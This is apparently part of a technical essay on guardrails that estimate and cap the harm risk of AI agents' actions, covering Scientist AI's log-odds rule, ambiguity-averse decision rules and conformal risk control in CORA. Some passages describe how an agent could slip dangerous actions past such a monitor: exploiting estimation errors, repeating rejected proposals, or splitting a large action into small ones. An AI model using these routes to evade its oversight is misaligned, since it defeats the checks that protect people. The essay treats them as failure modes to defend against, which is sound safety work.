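Researchers have begun to apply such methods to larger models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that, for some queries, harmful answers appeared only after 10,000 or more samples. Its method samples answers from a version of the model made less safe, then corrects for the difference. It is hard to make the unsafe version produce the same kinds of harm as the original, and any kind it never produces adds nothing to the estimate. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026),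 in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and regularly shift effort to unfinished answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event. They report more efficient and reliable estimates on safety tasks for both small and large models.

A guardrail could use the same techniques to estimate the total posterior probability of the dangerous theories. It would need a sampler that draws theories in the right proportions and a quick way to tell whether each one is dangerous. Wu and Hilton had both, because they chose the source of the inputs and could read the output directly. They could also check their estimates against billions of runs. A designer has no such check for theories about the open world, so an estimate of one in a billion could be wrong by a factor of a million without anyone noticing.

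### Errors that favour dangerous actions

If the guardrail tests plausibility correctly, the highest harm probability among the theories it has found can't exceed the highest in the whole plausible set, and it will often be lower. An incomplete search can therefore only underestimate the maximum, whereas an average from random samples can be too high or too low. The alpha rule's guarantee assumes the true maximum, so it doesn't apply to the result of an incomplete search.

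An agent that looks for high-reward actions makes this worse. Suppose it considers 100 dangerous actions, all more rewarding than the safe ones, and the guardrail has an independent 1% chance of missing the danger in each. There is a 63% chance that at least one dangerous action passes, and if that happens, the agent will choose a dangerous one.

Small random errors have a similar effect. Suppose an agent can choose among 1,000 actions that each carry a 1% risk, and the guardrail's estimates are typically off by a factor of two in either direction. The lowest of the 1,000 estimates will usually be about a ninth of the true risk, so at C = 0.002 the guardrail would let that action through. This can happen even if the agent knows nothing about the guardrail. An agent that can learn from the guardrail's past decisions may find such errors more reliably, and Bengio and colleagues note that neural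 networks are vulnerable to inputs chosen to mislead them.

A designer can add a safety margin to every estimate, though this increases over-caution. The guardrail can also run a second search, with fresh random draws, after the agent has committed to a proposal. If the second search also misses 1% of dangers, independently of the first, the chance that at least one of the 100 dangerous actions gets through falls from 63% to about 1%. The guardrail must also keep a record of the actions it has rejected, or an agent could keep proposing the same one until both searches happened to miss the danger.

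But independence is hard to achieve. Two GFlowNets trained in the same way may both fail to build the same kind of theory, and two ensembles may share a mistaken assumption. If the two searches miss the same dangers, the chance that a dangerous action passes is still 63%. Disagreement between searches shows that at least one has missed something, but they may agree only because both missed the same thing.

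## Average risk, worst plausible risk and the size of the stakes

A guardrail that only averages risk across its theories does not have to find the worst one. In the slot-machine simulation, averaging also did about as well as the alpha rule at middling settings. Bengio and colleagues' July 2026 safety case for Scientist AI uses an average and has no set of plausible theories.

### Comparing harm with doing nothing

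Scientist AI is built around a Predictor, a neural network that estimates how probable a statement is, given other statements. Its training aims at a Bayesian posterior, so each answer should already be an average over all the theories. Before the system releases an output, the guardrail asks the Predictor for two probabilities of harm: p₁ if the system releases the output, and p₀ if it withholds it. The guardrail then compares their log-odds:

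Increase in log-odds = ln[p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)] − ln[p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀)]

A negative result counts as zero. The guardrail withholds the output if the increase is at least κ (kappa). Bengio and colleagues write this threshold as α, but it is unrelated to the alpha rule.

If κ is 0.69, an output passes as long as it less than doubles the odds of harm. How much extra risk this permits depends on how dangerous it is to do nothing:

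| Harm probability if the system withholds the output | Upper limit if it releases the output | Extra risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million | 1 in a million |
| 1% | 2% | 1 percentage point |
| 50% | 67% | 17 percentage points |

Worst-case guardrails may reject their own fallback of doing nothing. This comparison solves that problem because doing nothing can't increase the odds of harm relative to itself, so it always passes. But the comparison works only if doing nothing is the cautious choice. If a car has a 50% chance of crashing when the guardrail does nothing, the rule would permit a manoeuvre with a 60% chance of crashing. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold needs separate analysis where abstaining is itself risky, and that an agent needs a safe default action.

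Averaging doesn't necessarily prevent over-caution either. Suppose the "tripwire" theory, that deleting the folder wipes the server, has a posterior of 0.001, and leaving the folder alone carries a one-in-a-million risk of harm. Even if the deletion is no riskier than that under every other theory, including "tripwire" raises the average odds of harm about a thousandfold. The deletion then passes only if κ is above 6.9.

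Errors in the Predictor also matter more when the probability of harm is low. An error of 0.0001 makes little difference when harm is as likely as not, but it can hide a hundredfold increase from one in a million. The design also raises any probability below a small floor to that floor, to keep log-odds finite. With a floor of one in a million, a rise from one in a billion to one in ten million would not change the log-odds.

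A worst-case guardrail could also compare the risk of an action with the risk of doing nothing, under each theory separately. Suppose that under one theory, the chance of data loss is 50% whatever the agent does, because the disk is failing. Under another, it is 0.1% if the agent deletes the folder and zero otherwise. With a threshold of C = 0.1, the ordinary worst-case rule rejects both deleting the folder and leaving it alone. If the guardrail subtracts the risk of doing nothing under each theory, the largest increase is 0.1 percentage points, and the deletion passes. As long as the true theory is in the plausible set, the true increase can't be higher than that.

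### What the Scientist AI theorem covers

The main theorem in the safety case gives an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. Bengio and colleagues group possible Predictors by training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the posterior. The limit is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, multiplied by the largest factor by which training could increase such a share. Neither number can be computed directly in practice.

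They expect the first number to be tiny, because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot gradually harms 100 users, and the guardrail has to misjudge 100 exchanges with each. If 1% of Predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They describe this figure as illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. Real errors could be far from independent, because one misunderstanding of what counts as manipulation could cause all of them.

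The theorem also excludes honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and it leaves open whether a guardrail with the ideal posterior would recognise the hazard. Bengio and colleagues therefore add a separate condition that such a guardrail must keep the total increase in risk below a limit for the whole system. Designers have to check or assume this condition.

Even if every output stays within its limit, the total can exceed its own. If the increases in log-odds added up, a hundred outputs that each raised the log-odds by 0.05 would multiply the odds of harm by about 148. A designer could divide the total limit among the outputs, but to keep the odds from doubling over a thousand outputs, each could raise them by only about 0.07%, and the Predictor would have to detect differences that small. Bengio and colleagues leave methods for managing such a budget to future work.

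### When an average gives a guarantee

A strict enough threshold on the average harm probability can also limit the harm probability under the true theory. Let A be the average harm probability, P* the posterior probability of the true theory and h* the harm probability under that theory.

1. A is the sum of posterior times harm probability over all theories. No term is negative, so A ≥ P* × h*.
2. Dividing by P* gives h* ≤ A ÷ P*.
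3. With probability at least 1 − δ, P* never falls below δ × P(τ*), where P(τ*) is the true theory's prior. This is the floor behind the alpha rule's guarantee.
4. With the same probability, h* ≤ A ÷ [δ × P(τ*)] at every moment.

So if the guardrail accepts an action only when A is at most C × δ × P(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ it never accepts an action whose true harm probability is above C.

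Bengio and colleagues proved a similar limit using the largest single product of posterior and harm probability instead of the average, A. Their limit is never looser, because the largest product is one of the terms in A and can't exceed it. In the example with six theories, again with a prior of 0.6 and δ at 0.1, using the average raises the limit on the true harm probability from 0.135 to 0.22. The gap can be much wider. When a danger with 10% of the posterior was split into 1,000 equal variants, the average was about a hundred times the largest product.

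Averaging with this guarantee is also at least as cautious as a worst-case guardrail that gives the same assurance by considering every theory with a posterior of at least δ × P(τ*). If the worst-case guardrail rejects an action, at least one such theory has a harm probability above C. That theory's posterior times its harm probability exceeds C × δ × P(τ*), so the averaging guardrail rejects the action too. The averaging guardrail may also reject actions that the worst-case guardrail would allow, because many small risks can add up.

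A designer who wants a guarantee that holds whichever theory is true therefore has good reason to use a plausible set, but one who trusts the prior and wants to keep average harm low doesn't need it.

### Costs, benefits and the lowest expected value

Decision theory gives a reason for choosing a particular C. Suppose an action brings a benefit b, and harm would cost L. If doing nothing carries no risk, the expected gain from acting is b − p × L, where p is the average harm probability. The guardrail should therefore reject the action when:

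p > b ÷ L

If deleting the folder saves $100 and wiping the server would cost $1 million, C should be 0.0001. A guardrail that uses the same C for every action will be too strict about some and too lenient about others, unless the ratio of benefit to loss is always the same.

The classic objection to averaging is that an average doesn't show how much evidence supports it. The economist David Schmeidler compared a coin that people have tested thoroughly with one they know nothing about. Someone might give heads a probability of 50% for both, but have a good reason only for the first. A defender of averaging can reply that the amount of evidence matters when deciding whether to gather more, but not for a single bet at fixed odds. Averaging also avoids the problem with the inventory tool, whose answer raised the alarm whichever server it named. The average risk before a question equals the average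 of the risks after each possible answer, weighted by how probable each answer is, so the risk can't rise after every answer.

In 1989 Schmeidler and Itzhak Gilboa gave axioms for a more cautious rule, maxmin expected utility, which chooses the action with the highest worst-case expected utility. Infra-Bayesian learners do the same within each hypothesis. If doing nothing has a known value of zero, the rule rejects an action when its highest harm probability in the set exceeds b ÷ L. A worst-case guardrail with C set to b ÷ L follows the same rule.

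Critics find it almost paranoid to assume that the worst distribution in the set is always the right one. Defenders answer that the set in the theorem describes how a person chooses. It reflects both their information and their dislike of uncertainty, so it needn't contain every distribution that fits the evidence, and a bolder person has a smaller set. This answer helps an economist who infers the set from people's choices, but a guardrail's designer has to choose the set first.

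### Between the average and the worst case

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed a rule that needs no hard boundary. It calculates an action's expected value under each theory, passes that value through a curve, and averages the results using the probabilities of the theories. If the curve bends so that bad results count for more than good ones, the rule is averse to ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about which probabilities are right. With an exponential curve, the equivalent for a guardrail is:

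Smooth harm score = (1/a) × ln[the sum of P(τ | D) × e^(a × h(τ)) over all theories τ]

Here h(τ) is the harm probability under theory τ, and a sets the degree of caution. In the example with six theories, the score runs from the average to the worst case:

| a | Smooth harm score |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.013 |
| 1 | 0.019 |
| 5 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.93 |
| Towards infinity | 1 |

At C = 0.03, the action passes when a = 1 but not when a = 5. Splitting a theory into variants with the same harm probability doesn't affect the score, because the formula adds up their posteriors. Caution also grows with the possible loss. If the formula uses expected losses instead of harm probabilities, multiplying the loss by ten has the same effect as multiplying a by ten.

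One objection is that the rule requires a probability for every theory, which people often can't supply. A Bayesian guardrail already has these probabilities, though they may be wrong. *Model and Predictive Uncertainty* (Denti and Pomatto, 2022) gave the rule an axiomatic foundation and studied a special case in which the decision maker believes that data can reveal the true probabilities. "Tripwire" falls outside that case if the guardrail never deletes the folder. In 2010 Larry Epstein raised another objection, using thought experiments about drawing balls from urns. *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model* replies that the model handles these experiments naturally and that they show some of its strengths compared with maxmin.

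Hansen and Sargent reach a similar compromise by penalising alternative models according to how far they are from a working model. A guardrail could apply their penalty to the weights it gives its theories:

Penalised harm score = the highest value, over all possible weights, of [average harm probability under those weights − θ × relative entropy from the posterior]

θ (theta) is the price of moving away from the posterior. With θ at 0.2, the worst weights in the example raise the average harm probability to 0.448, mostly by moving weight to theory 5. The penalty is 0.312, which leaves a score of 0.136. That is exactly the smooth score with a at 5, and the two formulas always agree when θ = 1/a.

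In 2006 Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini gave axioms for a general family of such penalties. The family includes a hard cut-off, where the penalty is zero inside the set and infinite outside it. The main practical objection is that a designer has to decide how large the penalties should be. Hansen and Sargent use detection-error probabilities to set the size, so that it depends on how easy it is to tell the models apart using data.

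However, getting a guarantee from a soft penalty makes the guardrail very sensitive to improbable theories. Putting all the weight on the true theory incurs a penalty of θ × ln(1/P*), so the true harm probability is at most the score plus that penalty. For a true theory 100 bits long, with δ at 0.01, ln(1/P*) can be as high as 74. To keep the penalty down to 0.01, θ has to be about 1/7,400. If C is 0.03, an action then passes only with a score of at most 0.02. A theory that makes harm certain would block the action unless that theory's posterior was below about 10⁻³¹⁵⁰. The alpha rule could ignore such a theory at a posterior of around 10⁻³³, because its hard boundary, though crude, can exclude a far-fetched theory completely, however much harm it predicts.

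### Larger sets for higher stakes

Under all these rules, the designer could use the same degree of caution for every action. Hill (2013) argues in *Confidence and decision* that the set of probabilities should grow with the stakes. For example, a regional governor is deciding whether to allow a factory whose fumes might damage nearby maize. Experts disagree somewhat, but put the chance of the fumes reaching the crops at no more than about 1 in 100,000, and the governor approves. The governor then considers a proposal to grow genetically modified maize on the same land. The chance of pollen reaching other farms is the same, because it depends on the same weather, but the benefits and the possible damage are a thousand times greater, so the governor hesitates to rely on the same estimate.

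Hill makes the example precise with an urn of a million balls. The governor knows that between one and 10,000 of them are red, and advisers estimate that no more than ten are.

| Bet | If blue | If red | Value with 10 red balls | Value with 10,000 red balls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | +$10,000 | −$1 million | +$9,989.90 | −$100 |
| Large | +$10 million | −$1 billion | +$9,989,900 | −$100,000 |

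Both bets break even when the chance of red is about 1%, so a cost-benefit calculation gives them the same C. Under ordinary maxmin, the governor has to accept both or reject both. Under Hill's approach, the governor can trust the advisers for the small bet but not for the large one. For a guardrail, this means lowering the plausibility cut-off as the stakes rise, even if C stays the same.

Hill replaces the single set with a nested series of sets. Fewer statements about probability hold throughout a larger set, but a person can be more confident in those that do. A function assigns one of these sets to each level of stakes, and the person applies maxmin to that set. Hill measures the stakes by the worst consequence an action could have. Someone who follows this rule and turns down a bet must also turn it down when all the amounts are twenty times larger, but they can turn down the larger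 bet and still accept the smaller one.

Hill argues that the proposal does not let people change their beliefs to suit the decision, because the series of sets stays the same and the stakes only determine how confident someone must be in a belief before using it. Hill (2022) adds that a single Bayesian probability has trouble expressing such differences in confidence. Hill also shows that no ambiguity-averse version of the smooth model fits a governor who trusts the advisers for the small bet but ignores them for every bet with a possible loss above $10 million. A defender of the smooth model could answer that nobody needs so sharp a change at one particular sum.

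If a guardrail's list of theories is broad enough, some theory will predict the same catastrophe from every action. Measuring stakes by the worst consequence then gives every action the highest stakes, so the guardrail always uses its largest set. Hill chose this measure to make the proposal concrete and allows others. A designer could instead set the stakes by what an action can affect, putting actions that affect a test machine in one category and those that affect the live payroll server in another.

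An agent can also divide a large action into small ones. A thousand copies of Hill's small bet on the same draw equal the large bet. A governor who judged each copy separately would accept them all, and so accept the large bet that the rule rejects. The guardrail therefore has to add up the stakes of actions that could fail for the same reason, just as the Scientist AI guardrail needs a limit on total risk.

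### Setting the threshold from past actions

Some recent guardrails set their thresholds from records of harm, without using theories of the world. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents one for agents that operate mobile phones by tapping, typing and swiping. A trained model gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 1. Actions that score at or below a threshold t go ahead. A second model examines the rest and decides whether to stop, ask the user or have the agent reconsider.

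A method called conformal risk control sets t. It needs n past actions, labelled harmful or harmless, that played no part in training the model. The designer chooses a risk budget B and takes the highest t for which:

(number of harmful past actions with scores up to t + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ B

With 999 past actions and a budget of 1%, the threshold can let through at most nine harmful ones. The guarantee relies on exchangeability, which means that the past actions and the next one would be equally likely in any order. It follows in four steps:

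1. Suppose the designer could include the next action in the records and chose the highest threshold that let through harmful actions amounting to at most B of all n + 1.
2. Under exchangeability, the next action is equally likely to be any of the n + 1. The chance that it is harmful and gets through is therefore at most B.
3. The designer can't see the next action, so the formula counts it as harmful and let through. This is the "+ 1", and it can only lower the threshold.
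4. A lower threshold never lets more harm through, so the limit still holds.

This proof needs no prior and no true theory, and it holds even if the risk scores are poor. But its budget limits harmful actions as a share of all the actions the agent proposes, although Feng and colleagues describe it as a share of those the agent carries out on its own. With a budget of 1%, an agent could propose 1,000 actions and carry out 100, ten of them harmful, and stay within the budget even though 10% of what it did was harmful.

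Exchangeability is also a strong assumption for an agent, because actions in one task depend on each other, and apps and users change. Feng and colleagues keep related actions together when they split the data, and give more weight to apps that make up a larger share of actual use than of the records. But weighting can't correct for an app that never appears in the records.

They tested the system on 150 harmful tasks that people had written separately from the training and calibration data. The goal achievement rate in the table measures whether a system intervened correctly on each task:

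| System | Harm rate | Goal achievement | Unnecessary interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGLM, a phone agent, alone | 3.6% | 44.4% | 1.6% |
| AutoGLM with fixed rules | 24.4% | 47.5% | 46.2% |
| AutoGLM with another model as critic | 4.3% | 46.5% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5 alone | 0.4% | 37.5% | 0.8% |
| CORA | 4.4% | 79.8% | 19.2% |

CORA was much better at deciding when to intervene, but its harm rate was slightly higher than that of AutoGLM with no safeguard. On 150 harmless tasks, it intervened unnecessarily only 0.4% of the time. On MobileRisk, another safety test, it caught 76% of unsafe cases but flagged 54% of safe ones. In a test of 20 ordinary phone tasks, AutoGLM completed six without CORA and eight with it.

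A designer could also use conformal risk control to choose the alpha rule's cut-off. Lowering α only adds theories to the plausible set, so it never lets more harmful actions through, as the proof requires. The designer would choose the highest α that keeps harm in the records within the budget, without guessing the prior of the true theory.

Rare catastrophes leave too few records for this. Even if no past action was harmful, the formula needs at least 999,999 past actions to meet a budget of one in a million. Nuclear engineers face a similar shortage. They design plants to withstand a list of accidents called the design basis, and they may leave an accident off the list if it is too infrequent. Its frequency is uncertain, so they also need to decide how confident to be in the estimate.

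Hill imagines a reactor part whose probability of failure in extreme conditions lies between 0.0002 and 0.0005 with 95% confidence, and between 0.00005 and 0.00065 with 99% confidence. If the highest acceptable probability were 0.0006, the part would pass at 95% confidence but fail at 99%. Hill suggests that engineers might use a 99.9% interval for a reactor but a 95% interval for a similar part in a smelting plant, where failure would do less damage.
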